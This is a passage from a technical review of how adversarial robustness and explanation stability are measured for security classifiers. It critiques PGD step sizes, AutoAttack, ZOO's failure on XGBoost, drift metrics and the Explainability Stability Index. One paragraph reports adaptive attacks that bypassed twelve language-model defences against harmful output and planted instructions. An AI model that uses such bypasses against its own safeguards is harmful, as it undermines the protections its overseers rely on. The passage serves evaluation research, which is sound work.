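The same settings fail on the three-feature model. Ten steps of 0.01 lower its score from 0.6 to 0.25, and a larger budget does not lower it further. With PGD, the label would appear to survive a budget of 0.3, although 0.17 is enough to flip it.

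If this is the explanation, PGD's accuracy on the phishing data should stop falling at ε = 0.10. The published Robustness Index (RI) fits. A straight fall from 0.91 to 0.72 by ε = 0.10, followed by a flat line, gives an RI of about 0.75, and Rajhans and Khawarey report 0.76. A steady fall across the whole range would have given about 0.82. (A table in their paper lists the RI as 0.72, which is too low for a falling curve that ends at 0.72.)

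Reviewers questioned the result, and in a follow-up that July the two researchers tried five step sizes, each with ten steps. They used the full test sets for this, so the figures differ slightly from their main results. These are the RIs on UNSW-NB15, with the maximum movement worked out from the step size:

| Attack | Step size | Furthest a feature can move when ε = 0.3 | RI |
|---|---|---|---|
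| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.679 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.674 |
| FGSM | one full step | 0.30 | 0.713 |

PGD becomes a stronger attack than FGSM once its steps are long enough to use the whole perturbation budget. On the phishing data, PGD's RI also fell as the steps got longer and ended below FGSM's 0.677.

The numbers are convincing, but the follow-up's explanation of them is wrong. At ε = 0.30, ten steps of 0.01 add up to a third of the budget, not the full budget as the follow-up states. At ε = 0.033, clipping places a feature that has gone too far exactly on the edge of the budget, whereas the follow-up states that clipping keeps PGD from reaching the edge. The problem therefore lies at large budgets, not small ones. It arises on any data when the step size times the number of steps is less than ε,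 not just on standardised tabular data, as the follow-up suggests.

The follow-up recommends a step size of ε divided by the number of steps. This is better than a fixed 0.01, but it uses the full budget only if every step moves a feature in the same direction. If the gradient for one feature changes sign for two of the ten steps, that feature moves only 0.6ε in total. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses ε/4, so ten steps could cover the budget two and a half times. Croce and Hein ran PGD with steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, with and without momentum (which carries part of the previous step into the next). They found that ε/4 with momentum most often did the most damage, which supports this choice.

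The faulty step size also affects Rajhans and Khawarey's conclusion about defences. They retrained their phishing network on FGSM inputs, and its RI rose from 0.61 to 0.71 under FGSM and from 0.72 to 0.87 under PGD. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a model only with the attack used to train it, since the model may have adapted to that attack alone. PGD should have been the independent test, but its step size limited it to a third of the largest budget.

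*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (November 2026), a study of malware detectors, reports a similar result. At ε = 0.15, accuracy fell from 0.882 to 0.471 under FGSM and to 0.563 under PGD. The study takes this as evidence that FGSM's changes transfer better from one model to another. That is possible, because an iterative attack can overfit to the substitute model. Comparing the two attacks on the substitute would test this explanation. If PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM on the substitute but less on the target, the difference comes from transfer. If PGD is weaker on both, its settings are the likelier cause.

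### What AutoAttack fixes

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that an evaluation would not depend on someone choosing the settings well. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to cross-entropy, the usual loss function.

Auto-PGD sets its own step size. With the cross-entropy loss, it lowered accuracy more than the best of six ordinary versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, where very large steps worked best.

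Cross-entropy depends on the probability of the correct class, and its gradient vanishes when that probability rounds to 1. Croce and Hein replaced it with the difference of logits ratio, DLR. With z for the logits and y for the correct class:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Suppose the logits are 3, 1 and −1, and the first class is correct. The DLR loss is −(3 − 1) / (3 − (−1)) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5, whereas the cross-entropy loss drops from 0.14 to zero. The attack raises DLR until it becomes positive, which means the predicted label has changed.

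AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with each loss. It also runs Square Attack and FAB, which uses the logits to search for the smallest successful change. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four networks at a budget of about 8/255.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
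| Network with very large logits | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Network by Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The results for the adversarially trained network are what we would expect from attacks that work. The two gradient-based runs agree to within half a point, and Square Attack, which has less information, reduces accuracy less. For the network by Pang and colleagues, changing only the loss function moved the result from 89% to zero. On k-Winners-Take-All, for which the original paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, Square Attack reduced accuracy more than every gradient-based attack, and FAB did not reduce it.

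No single attack was safe to rely on. Auto-PGD with DLR was within 12 points of the best attack on every network. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

Evaluators can't use AutoAttack unchanged on most security classifiers. A model that only separates phishing from legitimate pages has two logits, so DLR, which needs a third-highest logit, is undefined. The version of DLR in the standard set, which targets particular wrong classes, needs at least four. Evaluators can instead use the difference between the wrong and correct logits, whose gradient does not vanish when the probability reaches 1. In Croce and Hein's tests, this loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on some networks and never more than 5 points better, but there are few alternatives for a two-class model.

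### When ZOO could not move XGBoost

Tree ensembles have no gradient, so white-box and black-box attacks can't be compared on them. The July follow-up shows that a black-box attack can fail badly in this case. On the phishing data, XGBoost's RI under ZOO was almost equal to its clean accuracy, so the attack had almost no effect at any budget, whereas Square Attack lowered the RI from 0.980 to 0.362.

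ZOO can fail against a tree because the tree's output changes only at its thresholds. Suppose a single tree gives a score of +1 when a feature is above 0.50 and −1 otherwise, and the input is 0.52. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing the feature slightly, say to 0.53. The score is still +1, so the estimated gradient is zero and ZOO leaves the input unchanged, even though reducing it by 0.02 would have flipped the label. Square Attack changes the feature by the full budget, ε. With ε = 0.3, it tries 0.22 or 0.82, and 0.22 flips the label.

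XGBoost adds up many such trees, so its score changes only when a feature crosses one of their thresholds, and a small change to the input usually crosses none. A random forest's score also changes in steps, but the follow-up describes its averaged output as smoother, and ZOO had somewhat more success against it. On the phishing data, the forest's RI was 0.915 under ZOO and 0.793 under Square Attack.

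Too few queries could also explain ZOO's failure, so the two researchers ran two tests. The first varied the share of features that ZOO nudges for each estimate from 12% to 100%, and the second varied the number of steps from 20 to 200. XGBoost's RI on the phishing data stayed at 0.970 throughout the first test and at 0.920 throughout the second. The random forest's RI fell slightly in both, from 0.957 to 0.926 and from 0.843 to 0.820. On UNSW-NB15, nudging more features lowered XGBoost's RI from 0.964 to 0.852, probably because some nudges crossed a threshold. This was still 0.55 above its RI under Square Attack.

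ZOO therefore passes the check on doubling the number of steps. The attack was stuck at its starting point, so more steps found no new errors. This check doesn't distinguish an attack that has finished from one that never started. Removing the budget limit would have exposed the fault, since a larger budget doesn't help an attack whose estimated gradient is zero. Random search would probably have exposed it too, since Square Attack is a form of random search.

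The gap between the attacks appeared on all four datasets, including the network traffic collections NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021. The last column gives the gap's mean and standard deviation over five random seeds, while the other figures come from single runs.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | RI, ZOO | RI, HopSkipJump | RI, Square Attack | ZOO minus Square, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 | 0.575 ± 0.029 |
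| UNSW-NB15 | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 | 0.534 ± 0.035 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 | 0.541 ± 0.023 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 | 0.537 ± 0.017 |

The gap is at least 15 times its standard deviation on every dataset, so chance is not a plausible explanation. HopSkipJump always did more damage than ZOO, but on HIKARI-2021 XGBoost looked fairly robust against it too. With 83 features and only eight rounds, the attack probably had too few queries.

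Square Attack's figures are still upper bounds on the true RI. On NF-ToN-IoT, accuracy at the largest budgets settled near what a model would get by always predicting the same class, possibly because the attack could make the model misclassify inputs of one class but not the other. Measuring accuracy for each class and running the attack with a much larger budget would show whether this is the reason.

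A weak attack can reverse a comparison between two models. The researchers retrained the phishing XGBoost model on data that included Square Attack inputs, and its RI rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under Square Attack but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO. The drop probably occurred only because the retrained model's smoother output gave ZOO changes in output that it could follow, but an evaluator who used only ZOO would conclude that retraining had made the model less robust. The improvement under Square Attack may be overstated because the retraining data included inputs from the same attack.

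### Adaptive evaluation

Every attack depends on assumptions about the model. ZOO relies on small input changes producing measurable changes in the score, and PGD with cross-entropy relies on the probabilities not having rounded to 1. A new defence may break such an assumption by accident, and its designers may then mistake the attack's failure for robustness. An adaptive attack is one the evaluator designs with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence, and they think tests with unmodified attacks have "very limited utility".

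Researchers took up the advice quickly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had undergone such a test, and got past every one using known techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an adaptive attack written for an earlier defence, and it did not fit the new one.

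Tramèr and colleagues found several mistakes that recurred:

- Some attacks were too complicated. The successful ones stayed close to plain gradient descent with a well-chosen loss, which also made their failures easier to diagnose.
- Some attacks left out part of the defence, such as a preprocessing step, and so optimised against a different model from the one under test.
- Some loss functions were poor measures of success. Even a perfect search for the highest loss could end at an input that the model still classified correctly.
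- Some defences included adversarial training with a weak attack. Several of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

Their attacks on defences that reject suspicious inputs show one way to adapt a loss. The attacker can choose an ordinary input from another class and change the attacked input until the network's internal values for the two are nearly the same. The network then treats the two inputs much alike, and a detector that relies on those values has little information to tell them apart. A more obvious approach is to give the attacker two goals, changing the label and getting past the detector, but a search may then make progress on one at the expense of the other.

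Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive evaluation can't be automated, because no single strategy worked against all thirteen defences. This is consistent with Croce and Hein, who offer AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences. An evaluation's result therefore depends on the evaluator's skill and effort, and defenders have little incentive to break their own work. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one re-evaluated earlier defences.

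The problem affects language models as well as classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve defences meant to stop language models from producing harmful content or following planted instructions. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences, although for most it had been near zero in their original evaluations.

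Even when a model has no defence, an evaluator has to choose an attack that suits how the model computes its score. XGBoost's designers did not build it to resist attack, but the flat steps in its score stop ZOO as effectively as deliberate gradient masking would.

### Why explanations cannot replace these checks

An explanation of an attacked input describes the input that the attack produced, so a weak attack gives the evaluator the wrong input to study. For example, ten steps of 0.01 can move an input by at most 0.10, so any explanation drift plotted at ε = 0.3 is really the drift at 0.10. The drift curve and the accuracy curve then go flat at the same point because both depend on the same weak attack, so their agreement doesn't confirm either result.

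Gradient masking can produce the same false agreement. In the three-feature model with its score multiplied by 100, the gradient of the probability is zero at the original input. FGSM returns that input unchanged, so the gradient is still zero after the attack. The model looks robust and its explanation looks perfectly stable. A gradient attribution of zero for every feature is a useful warning, since the model must depend on at least one feature. SHAP would not give this warning, because it does not use the gradient.

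Drift doesn't show that an attack worked, either. On the phishing data, ZOO shifted XGBoost's SHAP values considerably but left almost all of its predictions unchanged.

Attributions also don't show how far an input is from the decision threshold. In the single-tree example, suppose the baseline is below 0.50, where the score is −1. Inputs at 0.52 and 0.90 both score +1, so SHAP gives the feature a value of 2 for each. But a change of 0.02 is enough to flip the first input, while the second needs 0.40. Detecting this difference requires an attack that can cross the threshold or a proof that none can.

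## Measuring how far explanations move

Measuring explanation drift starts with the attributions for the clean input and the attacked input. For the three-feature model with a baseline of zero, the clean SHAP values are (0.6, −0.1, 0.1). The attack at ε = 0.2 changes them to (0.2, −0.3, 0), so they fall by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

To average drift over a test set, the evaluator has to reduce each pair of lists to a number. Studies do this in several ways, and whether an explanation looks stable can depend on the method.

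### Comparing the measures

A second change to the same input helps compare the measures. Suppose we move each feature by 0.2 in the direction opposite to the attack, which gives the input (0.5, −0.1, 0.4). The score rises from 0.6 to 1.3, so the model becomes more confident in the correct answer, and the SHAP values become (1.0, 0.1, 0.2).

| Measure | How it compares the two lists | Unaffected by | Attack | Reverse change |
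|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change | Average size of the change per feature | Direction of each change | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Cosine similarity | Angle between the lists, treated as vectors | Overall size | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Spearman correlation, signed values | Agreement between the two rankings | Gaps between values | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation, absolute values | The same, ranking by size alone | Gaps and signs | 0 | 0.87 |
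| Top-1 overlap | Share of the largest features found in both | Everything below the cut-off | 0 | 1 |
| Intersection over union | Features above a threshold in both lists, divided by those above it in either | Values on each side of the threshold | 0.5 | 1 |

The last two rows rank features by absolute size, and the threshold in the last row is half of the largest attribution.

The attack looks harmless by one of these measures and drastic by another. The features keep the order a, c, b when ranked by signed value, but b moves ahead of a when they are ranked by absolute value. A study that reports a rank correlation therefore has to state whether it kept the signs.

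Mean absolute change is in the same units as the model's output, and the evaluator can also report it for each feature separately. Rajhans and Khawarey did this for 256 test inputs per dataset. For the same total drift, the average over features is smaller when there are more features. A total of 0.83 is 0.083 per feature in a table with 10 columns and 0.01 in one with 83. Some studies use the L2 distance between the lists instead, which gives more weight to large changes.

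Cosine similarity depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline of the three-feature model is 0.2 for every feature, the SHAP values go from (0.2, 0.1, 0) to (−0.2, −0.1, −0.1) under the same attack. The values still fall by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively, but the cosine similarity is now −0.91 instead of 0.67.

Rank correlation gives every feature equal weight, so the order of hundreds of unimportant features can outweigh a change among the most important ones. Categorical features can also distort the correlation, because a table often stores a category with four values as four columns, three of which are zero in each row and receive zero attribution. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) avoid this distortion by merging the columns back into one before ranking.

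Top-k overlap is closer to how people use explanations, since an analyst may read only the first ten features. However, it counts a swap between the tenth and eleventh features as a full change even if their attributions are almost equal, so it can give a different result from the other measures. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, made small changes to network traffic records and compared the SHAP values of several intrusion classifiers. XGBoost's values kept nearly the same ranking and direction, but its top features changed more often and its attribution sizes drifted more than a random forest's.

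Intersection over union is a common measure of overlap between image heatmaps, but it is zero whether the highlighted region moves by its own width or to the opposite corner of the picture. *Position* (2026) therefore also measures how far the heatmap's centre of mass moves, how well the pixel values correlate, and how much the heatmap's concentration changes. The paper compares heatmaps of chest X-rays from two stages of training. With the LayerCAM heatmap method, the overlap was 0.78 for the InceptionV3 network and 0.52 for ResNet50V2, but the ranking of the networks depended on the heatmap method, so a drift figure describes a model together with an explanation method.

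### The drift that additivity requires

If an explanation method is additive, some drift is unavoidable whenever the score changes. The attributions for the clean input sum to f(x) minus the baseline output, and those for the attacked input sum to f(x′) minus the same baseline output. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the baseline:

Σᵢ [φᵢ(x′) − φᵢ(x)] = f(x′) − f(x)

The absolute value of a sum can't exceed the sum of the absolute values, so

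Σᵢ |φᵢ(x′) − φᵢ(x)| ≥ |f(x′) − f(x)|

The total absolute drift is at least as large as the change in score. In the running example both are 0.7, because all three attributions moved in the same direction. A successful attack on this input must lower the score by at least 0.6, so it causes a total drift of at least 0.6 whatever method it uses. The bound applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but not to LIME or plain gradients, which aren't necessarily additive.

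Some drift is therefore expected after a successful attack. Only the drift beyond the change in score is new information, and it comes from attributions that moved in opposite directions and offset each other. For example, raising a by 0.1 and b by 0.2 adds 0.2 to one attribution and subtracts 0.2 from another. The score stays at 0.6, but the total drift is 0.4.

Absolute drift also can't show whether a change weakens or strengthens the correct answer. The reverse change in the table strengthens it but produces the same absolute drifts as the attack (0.4, 0.2 and 0.1). All eight ways of moving each of the three features up or down by 0.2 produce these drifts, and only one flips the label. The signed changes sum to −0.7 for the attack and +0.7 for the reverse, so they do distinguish the two. But under additivity that sum is the change in score, which the evaluator could have read from the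 model without an explanation.

### Which class to explain

The inequality compares attributions for the same score before and after the attack. Software that explains whichever class the model predicts would reverse the signs when the label flips, as it would with poisoned models. It would give the attacked input attributions of (−0.2, 0.3, 0), and the total drift would appear to be 1.3 instead of 0.7.

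With three or more classes, explaining only the original class can hide an attack. Suppose the two highest scores are 2.0 for the correct class and 1.3 for another. An attack that raises the second score to 2.1 and leaves the first unchanged changes the predicted label, but the attributions for the correct class may not change.

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, solve this by averaging the total drift for the original class y and for the wrong class y′ that the model predicts after the attack. They prove that for any successful attack

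average drift ≥ ½ [f_y(x) − f_y′(x)]

The drift for y is at least the fall in its score, and the drift for y′ is at least the rise in its score. The fall and the rise must add up to at least the original gap between the two scores. In the example the gap is 0.7, so the average drift is at least 0.35. This limit doesn't depend on the perturbation budget, so a larger budget can't help an attacker get below it.

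On small networks, measured drift was not far above the limit, which is the minimum drift that a label change requires. For handwritten digits, the median drift was 9.82 and the median limit was 8.11. For CIFAR-10 photographs, they were 4.36 and 3.54. The label change therefore required most of the measured drift.

Boopathy and colleagues also designed attacks to flip the label with as little drift as possible. With class activation maps, an additive heatmap method for convolutional networks, these attacks reduced single-class drift on CIFAR-10 about three times as fast as two-class drift as the budget grew. The two rates were similar with Integrated Gradients.

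### Why gradients and drift agree

Rajhans and Khawarey compared the drift of each feature in their phishing network with its gradient sensitivity, the average absolute gradient of the loss with respect to that feature. They report that features with high sensitivity also had high drift, and conclude that robustness and explanations fail together.

In a linear model, this match is guaranteed. The SHAP value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the baseline. An attack that moves the feature by the full budget therefore changes the SHAP value by

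|Δφᵢ| = ε |wᵢ|

Like the drift, the gradient of the loss is proportional in size to the weight, by a factor that is the same for every feature. Ranking features by sensitivity therefore gives the same order as ranking them by drift, whether or not the attack succeeds. In the three-feature model, the weights have sizes 2, 1 and 0.5, and the drifts at ε = 0.2 are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

A neural network is only approximately linear near an input, so a match between sensitivity and drift is not guaranteed, but much of the match is built into how they are calculated. The example features that Rajhans and Khawarey give for the two don't overlap. They list insecure forms, the number of dashes and mismatched domain names for sensitivity, and redirects and links to external resources for drift. A more informative analysis would subtract the drift that the gradient predicts (ε times the gradient's absolute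 value for each feature) and examine what remains.

### Variation between runs of the explainer

Before attributing drift to an attack, the evaluator needs to know how much the explanation changes without one. LIME and the general version of SHAP rely on random sampling, so their results vary between runs.

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, measured how much explanations of four neural networks changed between runs. They explained the same inputs three times and calculated the average overlap between the most important features from each run, using the top 50 for the Android bytecode detector and the top 10 for the others.

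| Network's task | LIME | SHAP | Gradients and Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware, from app properties | 0.48 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Malicious PDF files | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Android malware, from bytecode | 0.04 | 0.007 | 1 |
| Vulnerable source code | 0.45 | 0.44 | 1 |

More than half of the top features changed between runs even in the best case for LIME and SHAP. If an evaluator attacked one of these networks and found a top-10 overlap of 0.45, the attack might have had no effect on the explanation. The bytecode detector had the worst results, probably because its inputs can contain about 520,000 instructions. LIME used only 500 variants per input, far too few to estimate the contributions of that many instructions.

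These are old results with small samples, and more variants would reduce the variation. The exact SHAP algorithm for trees doesn't have this variation if the background data stay the same. For sampled methods, the evaluator can use the same random subsets of features for the clean and attacked inputs, which removes some of the noise from the difference. The evaluator can then repeat the comparison with several seeds, because a single seed would hide the variation.

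Repeated runs also show which features an explanation can reliably rank. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) estimates the distribution of each feature's scores over many runs and measures how much these distributions overlap. Suppose one feature's scores range from 0.55 to 0.65 and another's from 0.05 to 0.15. If their order reverses under attack, sampling noise is unlikely to be the cause. But if both features' scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.20, their order could reverse between runs even without an attack.

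### Random noise of equal size

An explanation may also move simply because the input changed, regardless of the direction of the change. Random noise controls for this, as in Nassiri and colleagues' tests of predictions, but the noise has to match the size of the attack, not just stay within the same budget. FGSM moves every feature by the full ε. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε moves each feature by only half as much on average, so in a linear model it causes half the drift. If the noise instead moves each feature up or down by ε at random, a linear model drifts as much as it does under attack. The ratio of attack drift to noise drift is then 1, so drift cannot distinguish the attack from noise. In a nonlinear model, a ratio well above 1 would show that the direction mattered.

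This control matters most for plain gradients. Sarpong and Commey explain that many networks are built from linear pieces, so the gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at its edge. For a function that is zero up to x = 0.5 and equals x − 0.5 above it, moving x from 0.499 to 0.501 changes the output by 0.001 and the gradient from 0 to 1. With a baseline of zero, the Integrated Gradients attribution changes by only 0.001, as additivity requires.

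*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the same radius of 0.1 for random noise and for an attack that changes the explanation as much as possible without changing the prediction. On ImageNet photographs, the paper's new attribution method was more stable under the attack than the other methods were under noise, on two of three measures. Gradient masking can hinder this attack because a piecewise-constant gradient map gives the search no direction. The researchers therefore smoothed the network during the search, then measured the change in the explanation on the original network.

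Noise can produce impossible records in tabular data, as an attack can. Vascotto and colleagues compare two kinds of noise. The first adds small random amounts to the numbers and occasionally switches a category. The second moves each record slightly towards a real record nearby, so the result is more likely to resemble real data. They generate at least 100 variants per input, discard those with a different predicted class, and average the rank correlations between the remaining variants' explanations and the original explanation. They expect the second kind to give higher stability, so a study's choice of noise affects how unusual the change in explanations under attack appears.

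Each of these controls multiplies the number of explanations to compute, which can be slow. Tolay needed 1.5 seconds to explain 5,000 records for XGBoost and 701 seconds for a random forest.

### Separating flipped and unflipped inputs

An attack usually changes the score more when it flips the label, so additivity usually requires more drift on flipped inputs. The average drift over all inputs then rises with the attack's success rate, even if nothing changes within the flipped or unflipped group. Suppose the mean drift is 0.8 on flipped inputs and 0.2 on the rest. The overall average is 0.26 when 10% of labels are flipped and 0.56 when 60% are. In a plot against the attack budget, average drift would seem to track the loss of accuracy, but only because both depend on the share of flipped labels.

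Munilla and Khammas (2026), in *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, pooled the two groups. They attacked 100 test records per dataset with DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and compared the top 10 features before and after the attack. Two random sets of k features out of d have an average overlap of k/d, which gives the chance column below.

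| Dataset | Features | Overlap by chance | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT | 63 | 0.16 | 0.799 | 0.851 |
| N-BaIoT | 115 | 0.09 | 0.319 | 0.431 |
| BoT-IoT | 19 | 0.53 | 0.450 | 0.851 |

Munilla and Khammas conclude that LIME's rankings are more stable than SHAP's. However, both methods had high overlap on Edge-IIoT, where the attack flipped few labels. Munilla and Khammas describe predictions on N-BaIoT as very sensitive to the attack, so the difference between datasets may reflect how often the attack succeeded.

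SHAP's overlap on BoT-IoT is also below chance, so the second explanation tended to share fewer features with the first than a random selection would. This may be because the two explanations were for different classes. The study specifies the predicted class for the clean input but doesn't specify a class for the attacked one, and these datasets have between 4 and 15 classes. LIME has the same mean and confidence interval, to three decimal places, on Edge-IIoT and BoT-IoT, which suggests a copying error. Even if its overlap of 0.851 is correct, that doesn't make LIME the better method, because an explanation that never changed would score 1.

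Tolay avoided the problem by keeping only altered records whose label stayed the same and whose predicted probability of an attack moved by at most 0.05. This also limits the drift that additivity requires, so more of the remaining drift comes from attributions moving in opposite directions. The limit is tight only for explanations in units of probability. TreeSHAP, the exact algorithm for trees, usually explains XGBoost in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.94 is a change of 0.05, but in log-odds it is 1.84. If Tolay used log-odds, the looser limit could explain part of XGBoost's larger drift.

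### The Explainability Stability Index

A drift measure gives one value per budget. Rajhans and Khawarey introduced the Explainability Stability Index (ESI) in July 2026 to summarise the whole curve, as the Robustness Index does for accuracy. With D(ε) for the mean absolute change in SHAP values over all features and test inputs,

ESI = 1 − (1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max D(ε) / D(ε_max) dε

Dividing by the drift at the largest budget puts the index on a scale from 0 to 1, provided drift never falls as the budget grows. It also removes all information about the size of the drift. If drift grows in proportion to the budget, D(ε) = kε, the ratio inside the integral is ε/ε_max, which averages 0.5, so ESI is 0.5 for every k. The three-feature model has an ESI of 0.5, and so would a model with weights a hundred times larger.

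Four invented drift curves show what the index does measure:

| Budget ε | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift of model P | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Drift of model Q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Drift of model R | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Drift of model S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.83 |

A high ESI means that most of the drift comes late. P and Q have the same ESI, although Q's drift is a hundred times larger. R's explanations barely move, but R has the lowest ESI because all of its drift occurs at the first step. S has the highest ESI because its explanations stay fixed until the largest budget, where they change completely. The ESI is undefined for a model whose explanations never move, because the formula divides zero by zero.

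Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that ESI captures the shape of the curve and is best used within a single model. But they also use it to compare random forests with XGBoost, and suggest using it to choose between models.

### Random forest and XGBoost

They calculated ESI from 256 test inputs per dataset at ten budgets from 0 to 0.3. Their main results use ZOO, even though it changed few of XGBoost's predictions. They repeated the calculation with Square Attack as a check. The last two columns come from five random seeds with ZOO, and the other figures come from single runs.

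| Dataset | Forest, ZOO | XGBoost, ZOO | Forest, Square | XGBoost, Square | Forest minus XGBoost, five seeds | Seeds in which the forest led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.287 | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.117 | 0.125 ± 0.087 | 4 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.184 | 0.155 | 0.067 ± 0.015 | 5 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.214 | 0.159 | about 0.105 | about 0.105 | 0.025 ± 0.082 | 3 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.176 | 0.064 ± 0.068 | 4 |

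Every value is well below 0.5, so in all cases most of the drift appeared at small budgets and then levelled off. The lowest value is XGBoost's 0.056 on HIKARI-2021. If drift reaches its maximum at the first of the nine steps and stays there, the trapezoidal rule gives 1 − 8.5/9 = 0.056, the lowest possible value on this grid for a curve that never falls. XGBoost's explanations had therefore apparently reached their maximum drift by a budget of 0.033. One possible reason is that many traffic features take the same value in most records, and a tree's threshold may lie very close to that value. A small change would then cross the threshold, and a larger one would have no further effect.

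Rajhans and Khawarey take XGBoost's low ESI under ZOO (0.056) as evidence of substantial drift. But an ESI of 0.056 is equally compatible with a drift of 0.001 and a drift of 10, so only the absolute drift values can show whether the drift was substantial.

The forest's lead under ZOO is also uncertain. On the phishing and NF-ToN-IoT data, the forest's ESI varied across seeds with a standard deviation between 0.08 and 0.10, which the researchers attribute to the choice of test inputs. With five seeds, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the lead excludes zero on UNSW-NB15 and, narrowly, on the phishing data, but includes zero on the other two datasets.

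On HIKARI-2021, Square Attack reverses the order, giving XGBoost the higher ESI. This is because the forest's drift had reached 86% of its maximum at the first step, whereas XGBoost's had reached only 63% and kept growing. Rajhans and Khawarey call this an artefact of the normalisation, and point out that XGBoost's absolute drift was about ten times larger, at 0.063 to 0.101 per feature compared with 0.008 to 0.010. But the same normalisation produced every other value in the table, so if it makes this comparison unreliable, it makes the others unreliable too, including those that favour the forest.

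Absolute drift isn't a reliable way to compare the two models either, because their TreeSHAP values are in probability for the forest and log-odds for XGBoost. For the same change in a prediction, the change in log-odds is always at least four times the change in probability. It is about ten times as large near a probability of 0.89 and about a hundred times as large near 0.99. Both models classified more than 99% of clean HIKARI-2021 records correctly, so XGBoost was probably confident about most of them, and the difference in units alone could explain the tenfold gap.

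XGBoost's drift is also less striking when compared with the additivity bound. Across 83 features, a drift of 0.063 to 0.101 per feature totals 5.2 to 8.4. A record with a predicted probability of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6, so flipping its label requires a total drift of at least 4.6. To compare the two models fairly, an evaluator would explain the probabilities of both, which TreeSHAP can do with a background sample, and report absolute drift separately for flipped and unflipped records.

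## Tracing a successful attack to particular features

A success rate measures how often an attack works, but not which of its changes made it work. Suppose an attack adds 50 features to a malicious file, and a classifier then labels the file "benign". Five of those features might have caused the error, while 20 had no effect and 25 made the file look more malicious. A defender who knew which five caused it could monitor them or train the model to rely on them less. Average attribution drift per feature doesn't identify them, because a feature's attribution can change a lot without helping the attack.

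*Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) proposes comparing the features that an attack changed with an explanation of the model's prediction on the attacked input. Those changes are the only difference between the input the model classified correctly and the one it misclassified, so the explanation of the wrong prediction should point to them.

### Four metrics

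LIME or SHAP gives each feature of the attacked input a weight for each class. A feature with a positive weight points towards the class, one with a negative weight points away from it, and one with a weight of zero is neutral. The method considers only the features that the attack changed. Write P for their number, pos(y) for the number that point towards class y, and neg(y) for the number that point away from it. With k classes and t for the true class, the per-sample perturbation precision (PSPP) and per-sample perturbation error (PSPE) are

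PSPP = ½ × [ (1/(k − 1)) × Σ_{y≠t} pos(y)/P + neg(t)/P ]

PSPE = pos(t)/P

Suppose an attack changes ten features of a malicious file. In the explanation of the attacked file, six of them point to "benign", three point to "malware" and one points to neither. With two classes, a feature that points away from one class points towards the other, so both terms in the brackets are 0.6 and the precision is 0.6. The error is 0.3. The precision and error don't sum to 1 because one feature is neutral.

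The other two metrics describe a whole set of attacked inputs. The high-correlation rate (HCR) is the share of inputs that fool the model and have a precision above a threshold, which Amich and Eshete set at 0.5. The average perturbation error (APE) is the mean of the individual errors. With N attacked inputs:

HCR = (number of inputs that fool the model and have PSPP > 0.5) / N

APE = (1/N) × Σ PSPE

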